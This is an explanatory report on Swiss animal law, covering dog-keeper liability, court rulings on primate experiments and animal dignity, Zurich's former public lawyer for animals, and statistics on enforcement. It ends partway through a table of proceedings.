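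German courts also limit liability to harm caused by an animal's unpredictable and independent behaviour. A Munich court found that the rule did not cover a case in which a horse's front foot slid on damp ground during a walk (LG München II's *Tierhalterhaftung*, 2025).

Under traditional common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England and the United States, an owner's liability depends on the kind of animal. *Digital Analogues (Intro)* (Scherer, 2016) gives the example of a farmer's pet that kills a neighbour's chickens. If the pet is a wolf, the farmer pays even if it had always been tame. If it is a Chihuahua, the neighbour generally has to show that the farmer knew it could be dangerous. Scherer offers this distinction as one possible model for liability for AI systems.

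### Dangerous dogs after Oberglatt

In 2005 a pit bull attack killed a six-year-old boy in Oberglatt, in the canton of Zurich. On 7 December of that year, a member of parliament proposed a national ban on pit bulls. Other members called for stricter keeper liability and compulsory insurance.

A draft reform of liability law had already proposed making liability stricter by removing the due care defence for all animals. Stiftung für das Tier im Recht (TIR) supported this in *Tierhaltung / Revision Haftpflichtrecht* (2001) and also asked for compulsory insurance for dog owners. It thought the defence encouraged keepers to believe they could talk their way out of paying. Farmers refused to bear the cost, and the government later rejected such a broad rule.

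In June 2007 the Federal Council put a narrower plan out to consultation. Keepers of dangerous dogs could no longer avoid liability by proving due care, and the Council would decide which dogs counted as dangerous, for example by breed, weight or past behaviour. Swiss law already imposed this kind of liability for railways, motor vehicles, power lines and nuclear plants. One alternative extended the rule to every dog, which would have avoided having to define a dangerous one. Another added compulsory insurance.

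The Federal Council opposed compulsory insurance. More than 90 per cent of the population already had liability cover, according to the insurers' association, and officials could hardly check stray dogs or tourists' pets. The Council also feared that insured owners would take more risks, and that insurers could in effect ban a dog by refusing to cover it. The argument for compulsory insurance was that stricter liability does not help a victim if the keeper has no money.

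The federal government eventually dropped the stricter liability rule. The pit bull proposal grew into a wider federal dog bill, which failed in the National Council in December 2010. Most cantons passed their own dog laws instead. Some, including Zurich and Valais, banned certain breeds. Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft and Geneva already required a permit for certain breeds, and owners needed insurance to get one. By 2020, Beobachter reported, insurance was compulsory for dogs almost everywhere, though not for other animals. Künzli no longer saw any need to tighten the liability rule, since courts were already strict about the defence. Cantonal law had met nearly all of TIR's 2001 request on insurance, while Article 56 stayed as it was.

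The cantonal laws can also affect who pays, because courts look first to safety regulations when they decide what due care requires, but only specific rules make a difference. In the bakery case, St Gallen's dog law had only a general rule that owners must not let their dogs endanger or bother people, so the court had to work out the necessary care from the circumstances.

From September 2008, the federal government required first-time dog owners to attend a theory course and anyone who got a new dog to take practical lessons with it. Parliament later voted to abolish the requirement, which ended at the start of 2017. A course certificate did not protect a keeper from liability. The family with the dog at the bakery had obtained one five weeks before the accident, but the district court doubted that a shelter dog could have become reliable so quickly.

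It is hard to tell whether any of this reduced the number of bites. Between September and December 2006, cantonal veterinary offices received reports of 1,003 bites to people and 526 to animals, or about 3,000 and 1,600 a year at that rate. Officials assumed that many bites went unreported, and the figures did not yet give a reliable breakdown by breed. They also date from after the Oberglatt attack, so they don't show how common bites were before it. Any later rise in reported bites could be due to more doctors and vets reporting them rather than to more bites.

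## Animal dignity in court: experiments on primates

In 1992 Swiss voters wrote the dignity of living beings into the constitution. Keeper liability never depended on it, but statutes on gene technology and animal welfare brought the phrase into ordinary law. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court had to decide how much weight to give dignity when researchers in Zurich wanted to experiment on monkeys.

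### Dignity in the Animal Welfare Act

The Animal Welfare Act of 16 December 2005, in force since September 2008, defines dignity by describing how people violate it. The High Court of the canton of Bern (Obergericht des Kantons Bern) sets out the text in *Urteil SK 24 335* (2026). Under Article 3, a person disregards an animal's dignity by subjecting the animal to strain that overriding interests cannot justify. Strain includes pain, suffering, harm and fear. It also includes humiliation, far-reaching interference with the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use of the animal as an instrument, so a person can violate an animal's dignity without hurting it.

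A person who causes an animal strain does not disregard its dignity if a weightier interest justifies the strain. A court therefore has to weigh the interests before it can decide whether anyone violated the animal's dignity.

The Act has its own version of this test for experiments, which Zurich's cantonal government summarised in *RRB 1114/2015* (2015). An experiment is unlawful if the pain, suffering, harm or fear it causes an animal is disproportionate to the knowledge researchers expect to gain. Researchers may use more highly evolved animals only if less evolved species would not serve the purpose and no suitable alternative method exists. The cantons issue the permits, and *Güterabwägung bei Tierversuchen* (2011) stresses that the authority decides independently in each case. Parliament had refused to ban all moderately and severely stressful experiments on primates, and some opponents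 of a ban had argued that weighing harm against knowledge was enough.

### Two applications from Zurich

In early 2006, researchers at an institute of the University of Zurich and ETH, the federal technical university there, applied for permits for two experiments. *Urteil 2C_422/2008* (2009), the Bundesgericht judgment officially reported as BGE 135 II 384, describes the larger one. The experiment was to compare the neocortex, the most recently evolved part of the cerebral cortex, in 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys to find out whether its circuits follow the same rules in all mammals. The researchers planned to remove brain tissue from some animals under anaesthetic, and to measure nerve cells in others through electrodes during one to three days of anaesthesia. They would inject a third group with tracer substances, let the animals wake, and anaesthetise them again up to 14 days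 later. All the animals would die at the end.

The second experiment involved four rhesus monkeys and a much longer period. According to the Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009), the researchers wanted to study how the visual system learns. They planned to fix a head holder and an electrode chamber to each monkey's skull, then train it for 3 to 12 months. For the following year, the monkey would sit in a chair with its head fixed for up to four hours per session. It would look at two vertical lines and pull a lever to show whether the lower one was shifted to the left or the right. Correct answers earned drops of diluted fruit juice, and on those days the monkey would have no free access to water. After one and a half to two years, the researchers would kill it to find where in its brain the measurements had been taken. They hoped the findings would eventually help to rehabilitate stroke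 patients.

The cantonal veterinary office consulted Zurich's animal experiments commission, an independent expert body that must include representatives of animal protection organisations. The commission obtained three expert reports and recommended rejecting both applications, but the office granted both permits, with conditions, in October 2006. The commission and several of its members appealed to the canton's health directorate. In February 2007 the directorate cancelled the permit for the four monkeys and the part of the other permit that covered monkeys. The researchers lost before the cantonal Administrative Court in 2008 and then appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. In the neocortex case, the federal veterinary office supported them.

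The commission could appeal only because a Zurich statute of 1991 gives this right to the commission and to any three of its members acting together. The federal Animal Welfare Act of 1978 contained no such right, so the Federal Supreme Court refused to treat the commission as a party and considered its submissions only as those of "further participants". If the commission had lost before the Administrative Court, it could not have appealed further. Without the cantonal statute the permits would presumably have stood, since the only others directly involved were the researchers who wanted them and the office that had granted them.

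Appeals of this kind seem to have been uncommon even in Zurich. In *VB.2016.00048* (2017), the Administrative Court of the Canton of Zurich pointed to at least four cases in which the health directorate had ruled on appeals against permits.

### How the court weighed the interests

On 7 October 2009, the Federal Supreme Court dismissed both of the researchers' appeals. It applied the 1978 Act because the new Act had come into force only during the proceedings and was, in the court's view, no stricter on experiments. The 1978 Act limited painful experiments to what was indispensable, and a Federal Council ordinance prohibited any experiment that caused pain, suffering or harm disproportionate to the expected knowledge.

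The researchers argued that new knowledge about basic life processes was enough to justify an experiment, and that the authorities should not have asked about its later clinical use. The court replied that this would make sense only if nobody had to weigh the knowledge at all. The constitution gives freedom of research and animal protection equal rank, so automatic priority for research would be unconstitutional. It would also make the permit requirement pointless.

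The court then assessed the value of the knowledge. Knowledge that protects human health counts for more than knowledge about basic life processes alone. The court accepted that the neocortex project had an important goal, a first comprehensive theory of that part of the brain, but the researchers had written that this would take far longer than the three years they were applying for. The court counted only what this experiment could be expected to yield, because otherwise the authorities would compare the benefits of a long chain of experiments with the suffering in one of them. It rated the expected gain as low. In the visual learning case, two experts had supported the project and expected a significant gain in knowledge, but its clinical benefit was extremely uncertain, and the court rated its overall value as relatively low.

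Swiss authorities grade the strain on animals from 0 to 3. The court accepted the cantonal grades of 2 for the neocortex experiment and 3, or possibly 2, for the visual learning experiment. Specialists disagreed about how badly the head fixation and long sessions in the second experiment affected a monkey.

A judge cannot subtract one of these grades from the other, so a low benefit and a high strain did not settle the matter. The court looked for further considerations and found them only in the animals' favor. Monkeys are genetically close to humans and perceive the world in similar ways, and the 1978 Act already gave more protection to animals closer to humans. The court also gave weight to the dignity of living beings and, in the neocortex case, to the large number of monkeys. It concluded that both experiments were disproportionate.

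The monkeys' closeness to humans also explains why researchers wanted to use them. The experts in the neocortex case had pointed out that only humans and monkeys have such a highly differentiated neocortex, so results from monkeys can be transferred to humans. The Zurich government made a similar comparison when it considered a later project in 2015. The prefrontal cortex makes up about 29% of the cerebral cortex in humans and about 11% in rhesus monkeys, and its structure is very similar in both. In rats it is much smaller and structured differently. The similarity that gives a monkey's suffering more weight can therefore also make an experiment more valuable, and researchers who could show a convincing, near-term medical benefit could still win.

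### How much dignity counted

Although the constitutional clause concerns gene technology, the court took dignity into account in both cases. It reasoned that lawmakers can take account only of something that exists, so living beings must have dignity outside gene technology too. Tier im Recht (TIR) calls this the consensus view. Swiss courts cannot refuse to apply a federal statute because it conflicts with the constitution, but they can interpret its vague terms in light of the constitution. The court used dignity in this way to interpret the word "indispensable".

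It is hard to tell how much animal dignity affected the outcome. The court said that people may not equate it with human dignity, but that it requires them to consider and value other living beings, at least in some respects, as they do humans. It didn't say how much this requirement added. In the visual learning case, the sentence stating the result mentions only the monkeys' very special closeness to humans. According to the court's summary, the health directorate had reached the same result from the uncertain benefit, the strain on the monkeys and that closeness, without relying on dignity. The outcome would probably have been the same without the 1992 phrase.

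The decisive rule on proportionality was older than the reference to animal dignity in Swiss federal law. The Federal Council issued the rule in 1991, after parliament had tightened the Animal Protection Act in response to a popular initiative against animal experiments. The court did not rely on the Civil Code's declaration that animals are not things.

According to NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), the commission argued from animal dignity for the first time in these cases, and the court's reply gave later authorities a reason to consider animal dignity. The article also reports that the two Zurich universities were disappointed, and that ETH president Ralph Eichler feared damage to Zurich as a place for research.

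The rulings did not ban experiments on primates, and the court said explicitly that authorities could still permit experiments at degree 2 or 3, depending on the interests in each case. In 2007 a National Council committee had voted 12 to 8 against Maya Graf's proposal for a statutory ban. Animal advocates have sometimes read more into the judgments than they contain. Welt der Tiere's *Primaten in der Hirnforschung* (2016) says the court required special consideration of primates' intellectual and emotional abilities, but the judgments refer to their genetic and sensory closeness to humans. It adds, as a criticism, that the law had hardly affected permit practice by then.

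The permit procedure may soon change. In May 2026 an ethics commission on animal experiments responded to a draft revision of the Act. It welcomed the draft in principle and supported reforms to make the procedure more professional (Blattner, Ferrand and colleagues 2026, *Stellungnahme KTVE*).

### Animal experiments since 2009

The number of animals used in Swiss experiments has fallen since the rulings. Researchers used more than 760,000 animals in 2010 and 662,128 in 2011, according to *Steuergelder für Tierversuche* (2023), a campaign publication by the animal protection organisation Schweizer Tierschutz STS. In 2025 they used 507,863, the lowest number since the statistics began in 1983, according to *Statistics on animal experiments* by the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (FSVO, or BLV in German).

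Over the same recent years, however, experiments at degree 3, the most severe, have become more common.

| Year | Animals used | Animals at degree 3 | Share at degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 572,069 | 18,290 | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 556,107 | 19,712 | 3.5% |
| 2022 | 585,991 | 27,030 | 4.6% |
| 2024 | 522,636 | 27,380 | 5.2% |
| 2025 | 507,863 | 29,413 | 5.8% |

The first two rows come from BLV's *Bericht Tierversuchsstatistik 2020* (2021) and the third from BLV's *Bericht Tierversuchsstatistik 2022* (2023). Between 2019 and 2025, the total fell by about 11% while the number at degree 3 rose by about 61%, to its highest level in 26 years. The number at degree 2 was about 142,000 in 2025, the lowest in ten years.

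BLV's *Bericht Tierversuchsstatistik 2024* (2025) warns against drawing causal conclusions from such figures. A few projects can change the total considerably, as when the number of pigs rose to over 41,000 in 2023 and fell to just under 6,000 a year later. The office revised its guidance on severity in August 2018, and authorities have tended to assign higher degrees since then. Permits can run for three years, so some experiments in 2019 and 2020 may still have been graded under the old guidance, which would exaggerate the later rise. The office also links the long-term increase to research on cancer and on neurological and psychiatric diseases. Since 2013, the number of animals at degree 3 has risen about sixfold in the first field and threefold in the second.

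The 2009 rulings concerned 40 monkeys, while mice made up about 67% of all animals used in 2024 and 91% of those at degree 3, so the rulings are not a good explanation for the lower total or the rise in severe experiments. The figures for primates are more relevant. Their number fell by about 27% in 2024, most of them took part in observation and behavioural studies at degree 0, and none were in experiments at degree 3. This is consistent with a deterrent effect but doesn't prove one, because the report counts only the permits that cantons grant. A deterrent would show up mainly in the applications that cantons refuse or that researchers never make. The figures do show that severe experiments can increase under a constitutional duty to respect animal dignity.

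### The Basel initiative on primates' rights

Because a more important interest can always override an animal's dignity, the organisation Sentience Politics sought stronger protection for non-human primates through a popular initiative in the canton of Basel-Stadt. The initiative would have added their right to life and to physical and mental integrity to the cantonal constitution. The cantonal parliament declared it invalid in 2018, but the canton's constitutional court disagreed, and the dispute went to the Federal Supreme Court.

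In September 2020 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that the initiative could go to a vote, because cantons may grant rights beyond those in the federal constitution. The court also found that the initiative proposed separate rights for primates rather than extending human rights to animals, so it preserved the basic distinction between human and animal rights. The new rights would have directly bound only cantonal and municipal bodies. Basel's zoo and its pharmaceutical companies are private, so a yes vote would not have given their primates directly enforceable rights against them.

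Supporters argued that primates are intelligent, social animals with an interest in staying alive. They said animal welfare law protects this interest too weakly because it allows people to kill primates and to weigh their suffering against human benefits. Opponents, including the cantonal government, replied that Swiss animal welfare law was already strict and that fundamental rights for animals would blur the line between animals and humans. They also warned of consequences for research and said the zoo might no longer be able to put down a suffering animal.

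The two sides may have disagreed less about practice than they appeared to. Swiss law allows the state to restrict most fundamental rights for a sufficiently important public interest, so a right to life for primates might still have been weighed against other interests. But public bodies would have had to justify any interference with a right. On 13 February 2022, about 75% of those voting in Basel-Stadt rejected the initiative.

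### A pony, a goat and the crime of neglect

The statutory definition of dignity can also help people accused of mistreating animals. Article 26 of the Animal Welfare Act makes it a crime to mistreat or neglect an animal, to overexert it unnecessarily or to disregard its dignity "in another way". Under earlier case law, neglect counted as cruelty only if the animal suffered considerably. Courts dropped this requirement after the 2005 Act came into force, but they now require that the neglect disregard the animal's dignity.

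The Obergericht des Kantons Bern applied this rule on 11 May 2026 to a man who kept animals on a farm. His pony had laminitis, a painful hoof disease. Vets had urgently recommended special horseshoes, but he had them removed without consulting anyone and used hoof boots instead. He had also treated a goat's severe mange with soap and creams without calling a vet.

The High Court had convicted him of cruelty to animals in 2023, but the Federal Supreme Court overturned the conviction in July 2024. It held that the crime does not consist of "disobedience to a vet". The man had called vets for the pony and had it given painkillers, and although his care for the goat was ineffective, he had not abandoned it. The cantonal veterinary office called this decision a clear error.

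The Federal Supreme Court's own definition supported the office. Under it, a person disregards an animal's dignity if its welfare suffers because they do not prevent pain or suffering, and the goat had plainly suffered for some time. The court avoided this conclusion by requiring a breach of duty of a certain seriousness. Bound by that ruling, the High Court found that the man had respected the dignity of both animals. It convicted him of the lesser offence of breaking the rules on keeping animals, which does not require proof that he disregarded their dignity. It imposed no punishment because his guilt was minor and almost eight years had passed.

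## Zurich's lawyer for animals

The monkey cases reached the Federal Supreme Court because Zurich law allowed members of an expert commission to appeal. That right came from the canton's Animal Welfare Act of 2 June 1991, which also created a lawyer to represent animals in criminal cases.

Swiss authorities have to prosecute cruelty to animals whether or not anybody complains. Once they do, the accused can see the file, hire a lawyer and appeal. An animal can do none of this, nor can it report the crime. An owner can exercise the rights of an injured party, but most offenders are the owners, as Goetschel (2008) points out in *99 Tage Tieranwalt*, a report on his first 99 days in the Zurich office. Other people may report an offence, but this gives them no right to read the file or appeal. So if a prosecutor dropped a case too readily or imposed a token fine, the decision would normally stand.

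### A lawyer without a client

In 1988 three animal protection organisations filed a cantonal initiative that would have let them represent injured animals in criminal proceedings. Goetschel and Raess (2002), in *Schweizerische Strafprozessordnung*, explain that a committee of the cantonal parliament came to prefer a lawyer because it would not have to decide which organisations qualified, and because it expected a professional to know which interventions had a chance of succeeding. Neither man was impartial, since Goetschel had helped to draft the initiative and Raess was the lawyer for animals when they wrote. Voters accepted the compromise with 83% in favour, according to Stiftung für das Tier im Recht, and the Act took effect in April 1992.

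Under section 17, the cantonal government appointed a lawyer proposed by the animal protection organisations. He exercised the rights of an injured party in criminal cases under animal protection law. The Act gave the same rights to the cantonal department in charge. The first lawyer was Bruno Trinkler, who had just retired as the canton's chief prosecutor. He had no client in the usual sense, and neither owners nor animal organisations could give him instructions.

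The veterinary office had to send the lawyer copies of its criminal complaints, and investigators had to tell him when they opened a case. He could read the file, attend the questioning of the accused and witnesses, and request further evidence, such as an expert opinion. He received every decision and could appeal against dropped cases, acquittals and lenient sentences. Goetschel and Raess report that the lawyer's office appealed sparingly and did not contest sentences that were a matter of discretion.

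The lawyer had no role in administrative proceedings, such as those to ban someone from keeping animals, and the authorities did not inform him about them. He also could not decide which offences they investigated. Sometimes he first heard of a case when he received the decision to drop it, which left him little time to obtain the file before the appeal deadline.

Between November 2007 and the start of February 2008, Goetschel dealt with 145 cases, including 35 from his predecessor. Pets accounted for 74% of the cases and dogs alone for 62%. About 90% concerned minor offences, most often poor housing or supervision. He challenged five decisions to drop a case, gave notice of one further appeal and sent about 14 written opinions. He enclosed similar cases from a public database with these opinions, because prosecutors and district offices seldom specialise in animal protection. The database,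 run by the foundation Stiftung für das Tier im Recht (TIR), held 6,495 decisions by September 2009, according to the foundation's *Medienkonferenz* (2009).

### The Bergamasco

One of the five challenges concerned a 12-year-old Bergamasco, a sheepdog with a thick, matted coat. The *Beschluss vom 13. Oktober 2009* (2009) of the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich, the cantonal High Court, describes the dispute. On 2 April 2007 police found the dog leaning against the fence of its enclosure, unable to stand. Vets at the animal hospital found an ulcer with fly maggots on its lower lip and put the dog down the next day.

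The police reported the owner to the district office that handles minor offences, which asked the veterinary office and the animal lawyer for their opinions. The veterinary office found massive neglect. The lawyer, then Goetschel's predecessor, agreed and asked the district office to pass the case to the public prosecutors, who could pursue the more serious offence of cruelty. The district office did so in June.

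In November the prosecutors dropped the case. The owner had spent most of the previous months in hospital with leukaemia, and his wife had looked after the dog. The prosecutors accepted that she had fed it every day and might not have noticed that it was starving under its coat. A police officer who gave the dog water had not noticed the ulcer either. The prosecutors awarded the couple 1,000 francs in compensation.

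Goetschel appealed in January 2008, but only in the wife's case. He argued that somebody who fed and stroked a dog every day must have noticed an ulcer that a passing policeman could miss, and he listed Zurich convictions for similar neglect. Her lawyer replied that owners are worse than outsiders at seeing gradual changes, and that a neighbour had seen the dog moving normally the day before. He also asked the court to forbid Goetschel to talk to the press, but the presiding judge declined to consider the request. The prosecutors pointed out that nobody had photographed the dog, so they could not prove how thin it was or how visible the ulcer had been.

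The case would have ended in November 2007 without an appeal. The veterinary office had seen massive neglect, but it was the lawyer who took the matter to the High Court. His right to request evidence was of limited use because the dog had died before he heard about the case.

### What the office cost

The canton paid the lawyer by the hour for part-time work. The Federal Council reported in 2001 that this had cost an average of about 35,500 francs a year from 1995 to 2000, and about 40,000 francs a year in the last three of those years. It used the higher figure to estimate what similar offices would cost nationwide.

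For its estimate, the government assumed that costs rise with the number of people and farm animals in a canton. It used the number of residents in place of the number of pets, which nobody had counted. It divided Zurich's 40,000 francs by the canton's combined number of residents and farm animals, which gave about 2.9 centimes each, and multiplied this by the totals for other cantons.

| 1999 figures | Residents | Farm animals | Sum | Cost per year (francs) |
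|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich | 1,198,600 | 159,985 | 1,358,585 | 40,000 (actual) |
| Fribourg | 234,300 | 228,986 | 463,286 | about 14,000 |
| Switzerland | 7,164,400 | 3,485,506 | 10,649,906 | about 315,000 |

The formula gives a cow the same weight as a resident, and the result depends heavily on that choice. The national cost would be about 240,000 francs if scaled by residents alone and about 870,000 if scaled by farm animals alone. The second figure is higher because Zurich has few farm animals for its size. The government offered its own figure only as an order of magnitude and did not include any extra administrative work because it expected none.

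The annual cost of Zurich's office later doubled, reaching about 80,000 francs by the end of the decade, which a supporter in the National Council put at 0.08% of the canton's spending on prosecuting adults (Parlamentsdienste's *Gegen Tierquälerei und für einen besseren Rechtsschutz der Tiere (Tierschutzanwalt-Initiative)*). With 150 to 200 cases a year, the office cost roughly 400 to 530 francs a case. At the higher annual cost, the 2001 formula would give about 630,000 francs for the whole country.

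### The vote of 7 March 2010

Several attempts to extend the Zurich model to other cantons failed in parliament. The last was in 2007, when the National Council rejected a compulsory public advocate for animals by 79 votes to 78. That July, the animal protection organisation Schweizer Tierschutz STS filed a popular initiative with 144,844 valid signatures. The initiative would have required a lawyer to represent mistreated animals in every criminal case under the Animal Welfare Act, and cantons could have shared one.

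Supporters said the law was strict enough but that authorities enforced it badly. Pascale Bruderer, a Social Democrat, told the National Council about a man in Basel-Landschaft who had abused three calves so badly that two died in agony. He was fined 1,500 francs, although the law allowed up to three years in prison. Maya Graf of the Greens thought a specialist would also help farmers by judging complaints more objectively than officials who knew little about keeping animals.

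Several farmers in the chamber saw the proposal as a sign of distrust in their profession. Ruedi Noser, a Liberal from Zurich, objected that the text did not say whether the lawyer had to be a public official, and feared that private groups would gain a right to sue. The Federal Council had made a similar point in its *Botschaft zur Volksinitiative «Gegen Tierquälerei und für einen besseren Rechtsschutz der Tiere»* (2008). It argued that independent lawyers could become overactive at the cantons' expense, and that people might demand advocates for other interests, such as forests and waters. The Council also wanted more effective prosecution, but it wanted each canton to choose its own means.

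A National Council committee had tried to settle the matter by statute, and some animal protection groups had seemed ready to withdraw the initiative in return. The full council rejected the committee's plan by 91 votes to 64, so voters had to decide on a constitutional article that some of its supporters thought belonged in a statute.

Paterson (2010), in *The hoof, the whole hoof*, reported the day before the vote that the initiative was expected to win about 70% support, but 70.5% voted against it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are public advocates for animal rights needed?* suggested that a court case over a pike might explain the defeat. In February 2009 an angler had taken about ten minutes to land the 22-pound fish from Lake Zurich, and prosecutors brought a case against him. Goetschel compared angling to bullfighting and told the court that the man should have cut the line after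 the first minute. Goetschel lost, and the Swiss media ridiculed him, according to NZ Herald. The trial took place weeks before the vote, so it may well have reduced support for the initiative, but nobody has shown that it decided the result.

In Zurich itself, 63.5% voted no. In *Aufhebung des Amts des Tieranwalts*, a proposal to delete section 17, Zanetti, Egli and Heusser (2010) concluded that opinion had turned since 1991, partly because of how Goetschel ran the office. But someone could consistently have supported both decisions, because in 1991 voters approved a whole animal welfare act for their own canton, and in 2010 they rejected an obligation for all 26.

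### From a lawyer to an authority

The Zurich office closed at the end of 2010 because a national Code of Criminal Procedure, which the federal parliament had passed in October 2007, replaced the cantonal codes from 2011. Under Article 104, cantons may give party rights to further authorities, but not to an independent lawyer. The initiative's defeat also encouraged opponents. In NZZ's *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt* (2010), Goetschel recalls warning the initiative's organisers that they were putting the office at risk.

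The Federal Council explained in 2008 why a lawyer for animals did not fit the Code. The Code defines an injured party as someone whose own rights the offence has directly violated. Animals cannot be parties, so nobody can act as their counsel, and the offence does not affect the lawyer's own rights. Swiss law had stopped classing animals as things five years earlier, but this did not help them become parties. Zurich had given them a representative in 1992, when the law still classed them as things.

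On 10 May 2010 Zurich's parliament, the Kantonsrat, amended section 17 to fit the Code. According to NZZ, its members did not notice that they were abolishing the lawyer. The new version gives full party rights to the responsible department, which acts through the veterinary office. The department had held these rights alongside the lawyer from the start, so the change only removed the independent holder. A Kantonsrat committee pointed out that Zanetti's proposal would have taken the rights away from the veterinary office as well.

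The canton's health department promised that animals would not suffer. Its spokesman announced a new 40% post for a legal specialist at the veterinary office, at no greater cost than before (Tages-Anzeiger, *Im Tierschutz beginnt für den Kt ZH nun eine Probezeit*, 2010). Goetschel said that people might now mistrust the office (Schraner, *Neues Regime unter Beobachtung*, 2010). An office that inspects farms and issues permits may be reluctant to pursue cases that expose its own failures, a conflict the animal lawyer did not have.

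Kanton Zürich's *Gesetz über die Gerichts- und Behördenorganisation im Zivil- und Strafprozess* (2024), a draft law with an official commentary, explains that full party rights let the authority read the file, attend hearings, comment on other parties' submissions and appeal. The authority has no duty to use these rights, but it has used them. The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2021) confirmed that the veterinary office may challenge a decision to drop a case. The Obergericht des Kantons Zürich (2025) dealt with an appeal that the department had filed alongside the prosecutors. The court described the department's legally protected interest as limited to prosecution and conviction, which appears narrower than the old lawyer's right to contest a lenient sentence.

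St Gallen had never appointed an independent lawyer for animals. When the Federal Council surveyed the cantons in 2008, St Gallen's economics department could act as a complainant in animal cases, and a specialised official investigated offences against animals and the environment. The Code allows this because the department is an authority. In 1998 Bern chose a different model, giving the umbrella group of its animal protection organisations the rights of a private claimant, except in cases about animal experiments. The Federal Council reads the Code as ruling out private advocates of this kind. But Bern's veterinary office gives its views in criminal cases, as it did in the dispute over the pony and the goat.

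### Whether representation improved enforcement

The most impressive evidence for the office is that, according to Tages-Anzeiger, animal protection cases rose from 2 to 10 a year before it existed to 150 to 200 under Goetschel. But the lawyer could not open cases, so his party rights cannot directly explain the increase. Either police, veterinary officials and members of the public must have reported more offences, or the counting must have improved. The cantonal ordinance that accompanied the 1991 Act required investigators to notify the lawyer of every case they opened, which would have brought together cases that nobody had previously collected. Goetschel and Raess believe that the office also made investigators take such offences more seriously, which is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of better counting.

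The evidence on penalties is weaker. The Stiftung für das Tier im Recht said in *Was macht ein Tieranwalt?* (2010), a campaign flyer for the initiative, that penalties in Zurich were clearly higher than the national average. Goetschel's own figures from early 2008 show an average fine of 520 francs in 25 cases, compared with 458 francs nationally in 2006. He called the difference small and said he would not be satisfied with it in the long run. Higher fines could also reflect more serious cases or wealthier offenders.

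Appeals would be a better test of the lawyer's effect, because they are what a representative adds to a case that the state is already prosecuting. The caseload and the average fine don't show how often an appeal overturned a decision to drop a case or raised a sentence. Opinions from people with less at stake are favourable. Zurich's veterinary office told the federal government in 2001 that the lawyer had proved his worth, and the Federal Council agreed that such lawyers could improve enforcement, though it opposed making them compulsory.

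St Gallen's experience with environmental offences suggests that an authority can do some of the animal lawyer's work. Prosecutors there routinely send the environmental authorities the files of 60 to 80 cases a year and, in complex ones, invite them to question witnesses. According to the Zurich commentary of 2024, prosecutors readily accept the authorities' submissions, but authorities can make more use of party rights only if they already have the staff. In September 2010, three members of Zurich's parliament had already asked how the veterinary office would get the resources to represent animals effectively (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Postulat (Wirksamer Schutz der Tierrechte im Strafprozess durch das Veterinäramt)* (2010)).

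## Criminal enforcement of animal protection law

Party rights matter only once a criminal case exists. Whether the authorities open one depends on the Animal Welfare Act, the vets and police who enforce it, and people who report what they see. The Civil Code amendment of 2003 did not change that Act, but it could have made officials take offences against animals more seriously, which might have led to more proceedings or larger penalties.

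### Offences and penalties

The Act treats cruelty to animals as a crime and most other breaches as minor offences. Cruelty includes the mistreatment, neglect and disregard of dignity that the Bern court considered in the case of the pony and the goat. It also includes killing an animal painfully or wantonly, staging animal fights, abandoning an animal and causing avoidable suffering in experiments. The minor offences include breaking the rules on housing, breeding, transport, slaughter and trade.

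According to *Zwischen Recht und Realität* (Welt der Tiere, 2026), an article by two staff members of the foundation TIR, cruelty carries up to three years in prison or a monetary penalty of up to 180 daily units, and the minor offences carry a fine of up to 20,000 francs. A court sets the number of daily units according to the offender's guilt and the value of each unit according to the offender's finances.

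Cruelty to animals was already a crime when Swiss law still classed animals as things. Bolliger, Goetschel and colleagues (2005) explain in *Die Schweizer Strafgerichtspraxis bei Verstössen gegen die Tierschutzgesetzgebung von 1995 bis 2004* that the 1978 Act punished deliberate cruelty with prison, a fine of up to 40,000 francs, or both. Negligent cruelty and most minor offences carried detention or a fine of up to 20,000 francs, the same maximum fine as today.

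Everyday enforcement often has little to do with cruelty. In *Tierschutz*, the federal veterinary office's (BLV) statistics for 2021, the most common offence involving dogs was poor supervision (229 cases), ahead of poor living conditions (205). The supervision rule requires keepers to stop their dogs from endangering people or other animals, so it mainly protects others from the dog. The office also counted 67 cases of anglers using barbed hooks and 27 of drivers who hit a deer and left without alerting a gamekeeper or the police.

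### Seizures and bans on keeping animals

A fine does not take the animal away from its owner, but the cantonal veterinary office can do so under separate administrative powers. Article 24 of the Act requires the office to step in at once if somebody neglects animals or keeps them in completely unsuitable conditions. It can seize the animals without waiting for a court to convict the keeper. It can then house them elsewhere at the keeper's expense and, if necessary, sell them or have them put down. Under Article 23 it can also ban people from keeping animals for repeated or serious offences, or if they are unable to look after animals for some other reason.

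Anyone who ignores an order of this kind commits a further offence. In 2021 BLV recorded 104 breaches of veterinary orders concerning dogs and 35 concerning cattle. Some offenders had ignored a ban on keeping animals, and others had failed to report on an animal's health as the office had ordered.

The 1978 Act already let cantons ban people from keeping animals, so this power does not come from the change of category either. It is harder to find out how often cantons use it, because both the federal statistics on criminal cases and TIR's database leave out inspections, seizures and bans. If the 2003 declaration had made vets quicker to seize neglected animals, these figures would not show it.

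### Proceedings since 1995

Cantons must send their criminal decisions on animal protection to the federal veterinary office, which has collected them since 1982. TIR built its database in 2004 from this collection and from cases that Zurich's lawyer for animals supplied. Bolliger and colleagues counted 3,145 decisions in the database for the years 1995 to 2004, including acquittals and dropped cases. In the table, the figures up to 2004 come from this count, and the later ones are federal totals.

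| Year | Zurich | St Gallen | Other cantons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 81 | 19 | 90 | 190 |
| 1996 | 85 | 19 | 87 | 191 |
| 1997 | 71 | 12 | 100 | 183 |
| 1998 | 26 | 17 | 157 | 200 |
| 1999 | 160 | 9 | 190 | 359 |
| 2000 | 106 | 36 | 179 | 321 |
| 2001 | 92 | 67 | 186 | 345 |
| 2002 | 124 | 74 | 175 | 373 |
| 2003 | 113 | 158 | 259 | 530 |
| 2004 | 142 | 84 | 227 | 453 |
| 2011 | – | – | – | 1,226 |
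| 2016 | – | – | – | 2,368 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | 1,679 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | 1,918 |
| 2020 | 310 | 192 | 1,396 | 1,898 |
| 2021 | 303 | 168 | 1,460 | 1,931 |

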